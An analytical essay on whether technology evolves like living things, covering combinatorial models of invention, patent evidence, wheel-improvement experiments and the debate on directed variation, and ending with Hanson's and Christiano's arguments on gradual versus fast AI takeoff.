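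Within 250,000 steps, about twenty hours of computing, the standard version produced an 8-way AND, a circuit that tests whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and a 4-bit adder, though no single run produced everything. Progress came in bursts, although the rules and the rate of trials stayed the same throughout. *An Experiment in Evolution*, an extract from Arthur's 2009 book, describes long periods in which little happened, followed by the arrival of a key circuit and a rush of others that used it. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon afterwards.

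The most impressive circuit was an 8-bit adder, and its sheer improbability shows why Arthur thinks blind search would fail. The adder has sixteen inputs, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible input patterns. For each pattern its nine outputs can take 2^9, or 512, values. The number of different functions with this many inputs and outputs is therefore

(2^9)^(2^16) = 2^589,824, or about 10^177,554

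and only one of them adds correctly. If every trial drew one of these functions with equal probability, 250,000 steps would have no realistic chance of finding it.

Random wiring is not equally likely to produce each of these functions, however. Most have no regular pattern and would need enormous circuits, while addition repeats the same small operation column by column. The figure therefore exaggerates how hard an adder is to find. The runs in which Arthur and Polak removed needs are better evidence. When they took the full adder off a list of needs chosen for adders, the computer failed to produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps, although that adder is one of only 2^48 (about 280 trillion) possible functions. Without a use for the full adder, the computer rarely kept the parts that a larger adder required.

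Arthur's later accounts list the 8-bit adder among the ordinary results, but in the original paper it comes from a different version of the experiment. In that version, Arthur and Polak cut the list to needs they thought helpful for building adders, and the 8-bit adder evolved within 64,000 steps. With the general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. Arthur and Polak thus supplied much of the direction themselves through their choice of list, since the general list slowly produced a wide range of circuits and the shorter one quickly produced a particular complex circuit but little else.

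They also found that the method's success depends on the kind of problem. When they replaced the needs with random truth tables, the computer often failed to meet them, and random tables of intermediate size were also poor stepping stones. Building large circuits from small ones works when large problems contain small ones. This is true of addition and much engineering, but the simulation doesn't show how often it is true of technology as a whole.

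### Where new uses come from

Unlike Nelson and Winter, Arthur and Polak let the pool of techniques grow, but they still kept the needs fixed. Real needs change, partly because of technology. Cars created demand for filling stations, and computers created demand for printers that could handle images. Winters and Charbonneau therefore model both a society's techniques and its needs, problems and goals in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (2025).

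The management scholar Daniel Levinthal had already argued, in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), that a new use can matter more than a technical advance. He borrowed the idea of speciation, the process by which a population separated from its relatives becomes a new species. A technology may need only a small change to enter a new market. But the new customers want different things from it and may bring in far more money, so it can then develop quickly and in a new direction.

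Wireless communication was his main case. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz built a device that produced electromagnetic waves and another that detected them across a room, to test a physical theory. Guglielmo Marconi and others turned apparatus that was at first similar into a telegraph. A telegraph is useful only over long distances, which had not mattered to Hertz, so engineers worked on stronger transmitters and more sensitive receivers. Wireless telephony needed a continuous wave to carry the voice, and vacuum tubes eventually supplied it. Around 1920, companies began to use radiotelephone equipment to broadcast to the public. The transmitters were much the same, but the audience was now households, so manufacturers developed cheap receivers for them.

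Levinthal found that radio technology developed continuously and that the abrupt changes were in how it was used, although broadcasting must have looked like a sudden invention to someone buying a radio set in the 1920s. This resembles exaptation, because Hertz built his apparatus to test physics and others later put it to a use he had not intended. Levinthal's account is weaker on where the radically new components came from. The vacuum tube was more than a small adjustment to Hertz's apparatus, and a new market explains why engineers developed it but not how they were able to make it. Arthur's account explains the tube's later spread through one circuit after another.

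### More combinations than anyone can try

If technologies are combinations of parts, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parts give 45 pairs and a hundred parts give 4,950. If larger groups count as well, the total is 2^n − n − 1.

| Parts | Pairs | Combinations of two or more parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
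| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares invention to the work of an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plant varieties to produce new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* attributes to Weitzman the example of Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp in search of a working filament. Each trial takes time and money, and as ideas accumulate, the untried combinations multiply until no society could examine more than a fraction of them. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since the supply of possible ideas is more than sufficient.

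A laboratory that can test fifty pairs a year would get through every pair of ten parts in under a year. With a hundred parts it would need 99 years, and another hundred parts would not produce results any faster unless they also helped it test faster or choose better. Weitzman assumed that society spends a constant share of its output on research, and his model then settles into steady growth. The combinatorics that made the idea attractive have almost no influence on the growth rate. This explains how technology can accumulate smoothly even though the number of possible combinations grows explosively.

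### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for whatever does not yet exist but is one step away from what does. His original definition, quoted in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concerned molecules that a single chemical reaction could produce from existing ones. In a technological example from ProSocial World (2025), people could have put a handle on an axe hundreds of thousands of years ago, but trains came within reach only after the steam engine. Each invention therefore expands what people could invent next.

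Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write the idea (TAP stands for theory of the adjacent possible) as

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed over i = 2, 3, …, M(t)

Here M(t) is the number of kinds of things at step t, and μ is the fraction that disappears at each step. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i things from M(t), and αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that yields something new. Larger groups are harder to combine, so αᵢ normally falls as i rises.

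Suppose we start with two technologies, every combination works, and nothing disappears. The first two form one pair, bringing the total to three. Those three form three pairs and one triple, bringing the total to seven. The next two totals are 127 and about 10^38.

Low success rates delay this explosion without preventing it. Cortês and colleagues started the equation with two things and a success rate of one in 10,000 for combinations of every size, and the total took 7,800 steps to pass ten billion. About two-thirds of those steps passed before the count rose from two to three. Each new thing more than doubles the number of possible combinations, so each addition takes less than half as long as the one before. With the same success rate but ten things at the start, the explosion comes after 20 steps. Extinction makes little difference unless it is strong enough to destroy the whole collection.

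In another version of the model, things can also change singly, as when a designer fixes a fault in an existing product. Cortês and colleagues let single changes add 1% per step and gave combinations a success rate of one in a million. The total grew exponentially until around step 210, when there were about seventeen things, and then exploded. The earlier growth was so regular that the curve showed almost no sign of what was coming. A constant process of small additions can thus produce a discontinuity in the total, at least in a model.

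The equation assumes, however, that the number of trials grows with the number of possible combinations. A hundred things form about 10^30 combinations, so a success rate of one in a million would mean 10^24 inventions in a single step, all of which people would have to make. Weitzman's limit applies here. Cortês and colleagues mention a possible version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations are tried, but leave it for later work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that in some related models ageing effects prevent the explosion.

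### Did the Industrial Revolution have to happen?

In the short book *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, including Kauffman, apply the equation to economic history. They compare it with estimates of world output over 2,000 years and with American patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution was a combinatorial explosion that took a long time to arrive but was inevitable once the process had begun.

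The economist Arthur Diamond (2026) rejects this in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*. He calls the equation a curve-fitting exercise, in which the authors choose the parameters to reproduce a long flat line followed by a steep rise. They set the probability that a plausible combination succeeds at 0.0006, without independent evidence. They also rule out combinations of more than four goods, although a simple pencil has at least five components. He points out that Kauffman and others, in related work, explain the limit of four as a way to keep the numbers manageable in simulations.

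The pencil is a weak example, since a maker could join two or three parts first and add the others later. But the wider objection is sound, because many versions of the equation produce a plateau and then an explosion. That shape is therefore easy to match, and adjustable parameters help set when the explosion comes. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) reports rough fits to the growing variety of atoms and molecules over 13.8 billion years, of species over four billion and of human tools over 2.6 million. We can learn little about what was special in eighteenth-century Britain from an equation that fits all of these.

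Diamond also objects that fixed parameters leave no room for human agency. Laws, funding, and the persistence of inventors and entrepreneurs should affect how many combinations people try and how many succeed. His examples include Steve Jobs and Jony Ive, who made Apple's products by removing parts as well as adding them. The equation also cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England, and it implies continuous acceleration, whereas several economists think innovation has slowed in recent decades.

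Koppl and colleagues partly answer these criticisms in their 2023 book. They regard a good fit from such simple assumptions as strong evidence for the model. They say they assume favourable institutions only as a first approximation, and they accept that the model would stop applying before output became infinite. They also argue that even Edison and Jobs were creative by combining existing elements. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that inventors create from nothing, but it doesn't answer Diamond's point about institutions. If bad laws can push the success rate close to zero, as Diamond argues, the explosion was not inevitable. The model can leave out individual inventors without implying that they didn't matter, but because it holds the conditions they worked under constant, it can't show that those conditions made no difference.

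### The patent record

Patents provide a more direct test of whether inventions are combinations, because patent offices label each one with codes for the technologies it uses. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examined American patents from 1790 to 2010, separating inventions that refine an existing combination of codes from those that bring codes together for the first time. The balance between the two stayed steady throughout the period, but the creation of new codes, which the study treats as new building blocks, slowed sharply.

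The result supports Arthur's view that inventors can keep making new things from a slowly growing stock of parts. It gives less support to an explosion, because a steady balance means that new combinations grew roughly in step with the number of patents, as one would expect if inventive effort were the limit. The slowdown in new codes is harder to interpret, because officials decide when a technology deserves its own code and may have fitted new devices into existing codes.

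A new combination is not necessarily an important one. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2001 study by Lee Fleming, who found that patents with less familiar combinations received fewer later citations on average, but that their citations varied more. Unusual combinations therefore fail more often, but a few succeed greatly. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the evidence as increasingly mixed. It cites a study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents by Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili, in which patents that started a new topic came more often from search within one field than from combinations of distant ones. It also cites a study of 230,000 physics papers, in which two common measures of unusual combination were not strongly linked to recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel-winning papers. These findings count against using the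 novelty of a combination to measure how radical an invention is. They do not necessarily contradict Arthur, who could reply that his theory concerns how devices come to exist, not whether distant parts make better ones.

Researchers still use that measure. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) defines a new technology as the first appearance of two codes on the same patent, and tries to predict from the pair's first year how inventors will reuse it over the next two decades. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the language patents use around two technologies becomes more alike years before anyone combines them, with statistical traces as much as two decades ahead. The signal is visible only across the whole body of patents. It suggests that, unlike Arthur and Polak's computer, inventors do not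 choose their combinations at random.

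## The objection that inventors aim and mutations do not

Inventors usually have some idea of what their invention will do. Biologists call mutation random in the limited sense that an organism's need for a change does not make that change more likely, although some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. Technology depends heavily on directed variation, which is more likely to be useful than chance variation because someone or something aims it. Many critics think this difference makes the comparison with evolution useless or misleading.

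### The case against the comparison

The economist Edith Penrose raised the objection in 1952, when she attacked Alchian and others for borrowing from biology. Alchian had compared innovation to mutation and imitation to heredity. *An Evolutionary Perspective of Radical Innovation* (Carignani, 2018) quotes Penrose's reply that treating innovations as chance mutations "leaves them essentially unexplained", whereas they make sense as attempts by people to do something. She also thought imitation was a poor match for heredity, because a firm that copies a rival acquires what the rival has learned, while animals do not pass on to their young what they acquired during their lives.

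Alchian answered that the biology only illustrated his argument. That is fair, because his prediction about the motorists leaving Chicago requires only that cars without petrol stop. But Penrose's point about innovation still applies, because Alchian takes as given the methods that firms try.

The philosopher Jon Elster argued in his 1983 book *Explaining Technical Change* that natural selection favours a variant only for its present benefits, while people can forgo a gain or accept a loss now to get a larger gain later. A company, for example, can keep a loss-making project going for ten years because its managers expect it to pay. Lenski's digital organisms are consistent with Elster's point. A mutation that cut fitness by more than half came just before the most valuable ability, but the program carrying it survived by luck for long enough to acquire the next mutation.

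Nelson (2005), a founder of the field, offers some of the most detailed criticism. In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, he accepts that technology changes through variation and selection but denies that the details resemble those of biology. He points out that social thinkers had evolutionary ideas before Darwin. In 1724, Bernard Mandeville described the warship of his day as the result of many small additions over the years that nobody had planned as a whole.

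According to Nelson, much of the variation in technology exists only in people's minds. Engineers consider many designs, reject most of them after calculation and argument, and test others in simulations, wind tunnels and prototypes, so much of the selection happens before a product reaches its users. How much happens that early depends on the field. Engineers can test an engine on a bench, but managers can seldom find out whether a new form of organisation works without reorganising a company.

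Technology also has no simple counterpart of fitness. A biologist puzzled by the peacock's tail knows to look for some way in which the tail leads to more surviving offspring. Someone studying a technique must first find out what its users value and how their preferences take effect. Even when people agree on the goal, they often have to judge a technique by indirect signs. Doctors want screening to save lives, but Nelson noted that the value of mammography for all women was still uncertain when he wrote.

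A technological counterpart to the gene is also hard to find. An organism generally either has a gene or lacks it, whereas an engineer can half understand a technique or doubt that it is the best one. Some techniques are known only to a group, as when no single employee knows how to run a complicated factory. Nelson therefore objects to theories that look for gene-like units in culture, such as the meme, Richard Dawkins's term for an idea or habit that people copy from one another. He does not object to a broader theory of variation and selection.

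### How closely theories of technology follow biology

Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, proposes a test of how closely evolutionary theories of technology match biology. He lists six principles of evolutionary biology and treats variation, inheritance and selection as the core. The other three concern genes, the sources of new variants, and blindness, meaning that neither variation nor selection depends on foresight or learning. A theory is weakly analogous to biology if it has counterparts for at least two of the core principles, and strongly analogous if it has counterparts for all three and for at least one of the others.

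Brey applies the test to Mokyr's theory of useful knowledge and to theories by the historian George Basalla and the anthropologist Robert Aunger. In a 1988 book, Basalla compared types of artefact to species and single artefacts to organisms. Aunger proposed in 2002 that artefacts and memes evolve together, each affecting the other.

| Principle | Basalla | Mokyr | Aunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals vary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
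| Offspring resemble parents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some variants leave more offspring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inheritance works through genes | No | Partly | Partly |
| New variants come from mutation and recombination | No | Partly | Yes |
| Variation and selection are blind | No | No | Yes |
| **Result of the test** | **Weak** | **Strong** | **Strong** |

Mokyr's theory produces a strong result even though people in it deliberately choose what to try and what to keep, so such a result does not answer the critics. Basalla also gives human choice a central role, comparing the selection of artefacts to the breeding of animals. He observes that different types of artefact combine easily, unlike different species, which usually do not interbreed.

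Only Aunger keeps the claim that variation is blind. In his theory, a designer's thinking is a process in which memes vary and compete without the designer's control. This is hard to reconcile with routine engineering. An engineer who calculates how thick a beam must be often gets a usable answer the first time. To show that the process was blind, Aunger would need evidence that the engineer's brain had generated and discarded many other answers. Brey leaves open whether Aunger's view of the mind is correct.

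Brey argues that the blindness principle is too strict even for biology. Breeders have produced hundreds of kinds of dog by choosing which animals mate. Wild animals also choose their mates, prey and habitats, and those choices affect which traits spread. He concedes that wild rabbits do not choose mates in order to produce offspring with a particular coat, as a breeder might.

These examples mostly concern selection, but Penrose's objection was about variation. A breeder can decide which dogs mate, and so which existing genes come together, but has to wait for new mutations, whereas an engineer can work out what is wrong with a design and change that part. Brey is more convincing when he says that designers control what they make much better than what happens to it afterwards, since many carefully designed products fail in the market.

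### Where foresight comes from

The psychologist Donald Campbell offered a different defence in 1960. He used "blind" to mean that people trying something new cannot know that it will work except in so far as they have already learned something relevant, not that their attempts are random. Any foresight they have is the stored result of earlier trial and error by themselves, their teachers or their distant ancestors. Sight, for example, lets an animal detect a cliff without the danger of walking off it, but eyes themselves evolved through mutation and selection.

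Walter Vincenti, the historian who studied retractable undercarriages, applied Campbell's idea to aeronautical engineering. Wind tunnel tests take the place of test flights, and their results go into tables and formulas for later designers. Designers make real guesses only where this knowledge runs out, as they did with the undercarriage. Nelson agrees with Campbell that attempts at something new are partly blind.

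Campbell's argument explains well where foresight comes from, but foresight still matters. A designer who inherits a reliable formula needs far fewer trials than one who does not, however people first obtained the formula. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if it treats every successful idea as either a lucky guess or the product of earlier lucky guesses.

The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen avoid the problem by making a weaker comparison. In what they call generalised Darwinism, variation, selection and inheritance are abstract principles, much as they are for Dennett. These principles do not specify how differences arise, so they are compatible with deliberate invention. Darwin himself did not know what caused variation, and as Nelson points out, he had no good reason to rule out the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Hodgson and Knudsen add that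 human intentions themselves need a causal explanation.

This reply succeeds against the claim that directed change cannot be evolution. But principles that allow for any source of variation are little help in predicting how fast a technology will improve or whether it will improve smoothly. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that their principles are not enough by themselves and that researchers must add the details of each case. Their position is therefore fairly close to that of Nelson, who mainly objects to using biology's terms for those details.

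Devezas (2005), in *Evolutionary Theory of Technological Change*, thinks the comparison is more than a metaphor. He notes that the S-shaped logistic curve describes both the growth of yeast cultures and fruit-fly populations and the spread of new products, and he suspects that they share a mechanism for passing on information. The shared curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replicator example produced the same shape without assuming anything about how anyone had found the better technique. Devezas himself quotes the botanist Hugo de Vries, who complained in 1904 that natural selection does not explain "the arrival of the fittest".

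### Bacteria as the better comparison

Critics often contrast the way people borrow parts and ideas from unrelated technologies with the tree of life, whose branches divide but do not rejoin. Carignani answers that the critics are thinking of the wrong organisms. Bacteria can acquire genes from bacteria that are not their parents, sometimes from very distant relatives. Antibiotic resistance can pass between species this way. Because of these transfers, the history of bacteria looks more like a network than a tree.

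Carignani proposes that radical innovations in technology often begin when people move a working component from one industry to another, where it may take on a new function. One of his examples is the microwave oven. Its central component, the magnetron, generated microwaves for radar sets before it was used for cooking. Like the changes of use in Levinthal's history of radio, such a move can seem sudden even if the component improved gradually. Carignani thinks these transfers also explain why technology appears to inherit acquired characteristics. A firm that seems to have transformed itself may instead have adopted a component that others had developed.

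Gene transfer between bacteria is a counterexample to the objection about borrowing, but not to the one about purpose. A bacterium takes up DNA without knowing what the genes will do, and selection then removes most of the harmful results. The engineers who moved the magnetron into kitchens, by contrast, already knew that it heated food.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

If technology improves because people understand it, understanding should increase as a device gets better. Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this in an experiment in Lille, published in 2019. Each participant tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in 12 positions, which gives 12^4, or 20,736, arrangements. Participants had five attempts each and saw the wheel's speed after every one. They worked in chains of five,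 in which each person after the first received the previous person's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds.

Two things determine the wheel's speed. It accelerates more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it starts better when its centre of mass is above and ahead of the axle. After their five attempts, participants said which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. The average test score hardly changed, from 4.6 out of ten for the first person to 4.5 for the fifth. Derex's team concluded that people can get close to the best design by keeping improvements they do not understand.

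In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a short written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and they affected what people tried. Those who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, and learned less about the centre of mass than people who had inherited no theory. The theory made their variation more directed, but they explored fewer of the factors that affected the wheel's performance.

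François Osiurak's group in Lyon suspected that the test had hidden some of what participants learned. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the group, explains that participants could answer "no difference" for each pair, though this was never correct. People who expected each answer to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. The group built a similar wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group that had never used the wheel. In the new experiment, understanding improved along with speed. In a later paper, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, the group argues that reasoning allows people to reconstruct good solutions from what they inherit instead of copying blindly.

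Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Speeds again rose towards the maximum. In all three experiments, speed usually dropped a little on a new participant's first attempt, and they think newcomers were exploring for themselves before they used what they had inherited. They doubt that the experiment can settle the argument, because it records what people do and not how they think.

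The original result is therefore weak evidence that understanding is unnecessary, since changing the test changed the answer. It is also no evidence of blind variation. Even in Lille, participants tended to place the centre of mass either in the middle of the wheel or in the helpful quarter. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that learners "do not tinker at random". People can aim fairly well using a sense of how objects move that they could not put into words. The participants also had a clear goal and an exact measurement within seconds of each attempt, which few inventors have. They did not have to invent a new device, because the experimenters had supplied the wheel and the range of possible changes.

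### Family trees of AI models

AI developers leave unusually good records of which models descend from which. Many publish their models on the website Hugging Face, where others can fine-tune them, or train them further for a particular purpose. The new model's page often names its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these links to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. Instead of DNA, they compared the models' descriptive labels, such as task, language and licence, and the documents developers write about them.

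The trees can be used to test whether changes are random. Suppose a parent has 100 features and each of its children changes ten of them at random. Each child still shares 90 features with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they have mostly changed different ones. If every child instead makes the same ten changes, siblings share all 100 features but still share only 90 with the parent. So when siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, it suggests that changes run in a common direction.

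Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike on average. Members of a family also resembled each other much more than randomly chosen models did, so the models inherited features as well as changing them.

Individual features also changed in consistent directions. About 15% of child models had a different licence from their parent. When the researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fit the changes, 84% of the changes went in the same direction, whereas random changes would have gone each way about equally often. Developers tended to replace restrictive licences with permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. The stated task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only one or a few, usually including English.

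This is good evidence against random change in the labels, but a common direction does not prove that developers were aiming at anything. The documents also became shorter, and about 30% of those for derived models contained wording that marked them as automatically generated. If thousands of developers use software that fills in the same text, their models will look alike whatever they intended. The data also cannot separate variation from selection. A developer may try twenty versions and publish one, and the nineteen failures will not appear in any family tree. Random attempts followed by strict selection could then look like directed changes.

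Labels are also a poor guide to what a model can do. Laufer and colleagues did not examine the models' parameters or test their abilities, so a change from "translation" to "text generation" may reflect a new use for an ability the parent already had. They also left out models made by merging two or more parents, which they compare to sexual reproduction. Merged models were rare in their data, but they are the AI models that most resemble Arthur's combinations.

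### What changes if variation is directed

How much foresight matters depends on whether the intermediate steps are useful. Suppose a device needs three particular changes. A random attempt at a change has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, while an engineer's attempt has a one in ten chance. If each change is useful by itself, the engineer can keep it and go on to the next. If the changes are useful only together, all three have to be right in the same attempt. Assuming the chances are independent, the average number of attempts is as follows.

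| | Random attempts | Engineer's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Each change is useful by itself | 3,000 | 30 |
| The changes are useful only together | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

Foresight makes the search a hundred times shorter when every step brings a benefit, and a million times shorter when only the last step does. Biological evolution would almost never find the answer in the bottom row, so it depends heavily on useful intermediate forms, which inventors can sometimes do without.

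The evolutionary argument that each stage of a new technology must be useful in its own time therefore fails as a general rule. Nor can we estimate how long an invention will take from how long a comparable change took in nature. Lenski's programs never evolved their hardest operation without rewards for easier ones, but a programmer who knew some logic could have written it in an afternoon. Penrose and Diamond are also right that a theory of invention has to include the people who do it.

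Other conclusions do not depend on where variation comes from. A better technique with a constant advantage spreads as the replicator equation describes, however its inventor found it. Small improvements can still determine when a new ability becomes possible, as they did for the jet engine, because an inventor who knows exactly what she wants still needs parts that work. Selection remains important wherever people cannot predict what will succeed, which is why Nelson could reject most of the biology and remain an evolutionary economist.

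Aiming has a drawback when people share a mistaken idea of where to aim. Blind variation goes in every direction, so somebody may stumble on an answer that no expert expected. The participants who inherited a partial theory of the wheel explored less than those who inherited none. If all the engineers in an industry learned the same methods, they may overlook good designs for the same reason.

People can also aim at each improvement without aiming at what the improvements eventually produce. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* models a possible route from simple rollers to the wheel and axle. The wheelset, a pair of wheels fixed to an axle that turns with them, comes halfway along this route. It could not steer, but it saved effort in mines, where steering mattered little. On this account, its users only wanted to move loads more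 easily and did not need to foresee the wheel that turns freely on its axle.

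## AI forecasters who expect capabilities to build up gradually

Economists and historians use the history of technology to explain existing inventions, while AI forecasters use it to predict the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work, which may not exist yet. Many forecasters expect such AI to emerge gradually, but they disagree about what will be gradual. Some mean that progress will come in many small advances, while others mean that weaker systems will transform the world before stronger ones arrive. A third group thinks that AI may improve quickly but will take decades to change society.

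### Hanson on small advances by many teams

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the late 2000s against the idea that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his account of that scenario, which he compares to the plot of a comic book. A small team finds a powerful new design for AI, the improved AI helps the team find more, and within days or months the AI is better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined.

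1. Complex systems such as organisms, economies and large programs improve mainly through many small changes.
2. A mind is a complex system of this kind.
3. AI will therefore improve mainly through many small changes, most of which help with only some tasks.
4. Many teams will make these changes, and they can copy one another's or trade for them.
5. No single team is therefore likely to get far ahead of all the others together.

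Robin Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he mentions a record of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Performance rose unevenly, but the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which spreads out its effect.

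Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* records Hanson's view that the brain contains many different modules and uses several of them for each task. The more modules there are, the less it helps to improve one. If a task's time is split equally among five modules, doubling the speed of one shortens the task by 10%, compared with only 0.5% if the time is split among a hundred.

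Hanson accepts that early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could neither copy their innovations nor trade for them. Later innovators usually gained a smaller advantage. Europeans led the Industrial Revolution, but they needed to trade with the rest of the world, so their methods spread. Google's software put it well ahead in its own industry but did not let it outcompete firms in every other industry.

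Hanson uses evolution as secondary support for this argument. He says that brains resemble ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies, in which the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". Only some of these examples are biological, and most of his evidence about the size of advances comes from industry and research. Biology also supports him less than he suggests. In Lenski's experiment, bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate through small steps, but only one of twelve populations did so.

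Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff interviewed Hanson, raised the harder objection that a few insights might produce an AI that learns very quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished AI could be as complicated as Hanson expects, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning methods. This describes modern AI fairly well, since a short training algorithm sets billions of parameters that nobody designs one by one. Hanson's best reply is that past software is the natural guide until someone shows that AI is different, and in half a century of software few single insights have given their owners a very broad advantage. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle whether learning algorithms are an exception.

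Hanson also thinks that small steps give people warning. If AI needed one breakthrough that could come at any time, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving next year would be about one in 200. If it instead needed a hundred advances, each with an unpredictable wait averaging two years, the average total would still be 200 years, but long and short waits would mostly cancel out, and the typical error would fall to about 20 years. An observer who knew that half of the advances were still missing could be confident that AI was not imminent.

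Gradual progress gives useful warning only if the pace of advance stays the same. A hundred small advances give little warning if the last fifty arrive in a few years. In 2019 Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers reported slow progress in their own fields. That estimate now looks much too long, but he may have misjudged the speed of the steps rather than their size.

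### Christiano on slightly worse systems

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the gradualist view in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having very large ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce the post's central passage, which amounts to the following argument.

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse.
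2. The slightly worse AI would speed up economic growth and increase military power by nearly as much.
3. Extremely capable AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI is already transforming.

The reasoning behind the first premise is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and developers who want useful systems have no reason to wait for a perfect one. Christiano thinks the history of technology strongly supports the argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A chain reaction dies out without enough fissile material, so a bomb just short of the required amount does not produce a slightly smaller nuclear explosion.

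Christiano hardly relies on evolution. He regards the gap between humans and chimpanzees as the best argument against his view, and answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. His argument also doesn't depend on Hanson's account of the mind. In the discussion of his post, he called Hanson's claims about messiness and many parts irrelevant to the conclusion and said he disagreed with many of them. Even if intelligence turned out to be simple, Christiano would still expect people to build and sell a less capable version first.

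The weaker premise is that a slightly worse system has nearly as large an effect. This can fail, as it did for the firm whose translation program fell just short of the standard its customers needed and replaced nobody. Christiano's defenders can answer that customers differ. In the 1990s, tourists were using free machine translation that no publisher would have accepted. If each group of users has its own threshold, a steadily improving system meets those thresholds one after another, and its total effect grows fairly smoothly. This defence fails if many valuable uses share a threshold, for example because they all need an AI that can work for weeks without supervision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent, denies that a system with nearly all of the technology must have nearly all of the effect.

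### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano makes his forecast testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He likewise expects it to double over eight years before it first doubles within two.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" includes a four-year period in which the economy doubles, followed by even faster growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, about six times the world's recent rate of roughly 3%, at which doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from AI that produces growth of perhaps 50% a year to AI that produces 100%.

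The table follows two imaginary economies that have both been growing at 3% and both double in the fifth year.

| Year | Growth of A | Output of A | Growth of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 6% | 106 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 12% | 119 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 148 | 10% | 117 |
| 4 | 50% | 223 | 32% | 154 |
| 5 | 100% | 445 | 100% | 308 |

Economy A more than doubles in the first four years, so it has a slow takeoff. Economy B grows by only 54% in that time, so it has a fast takeoff, even though its growth also rises in stages. The test measures how quickly growth accelerates, so it cannot show whether the AI behind that growth improved in small steps.

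The terminology has caused a lot of confusion. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and moderate if it took months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It describes Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

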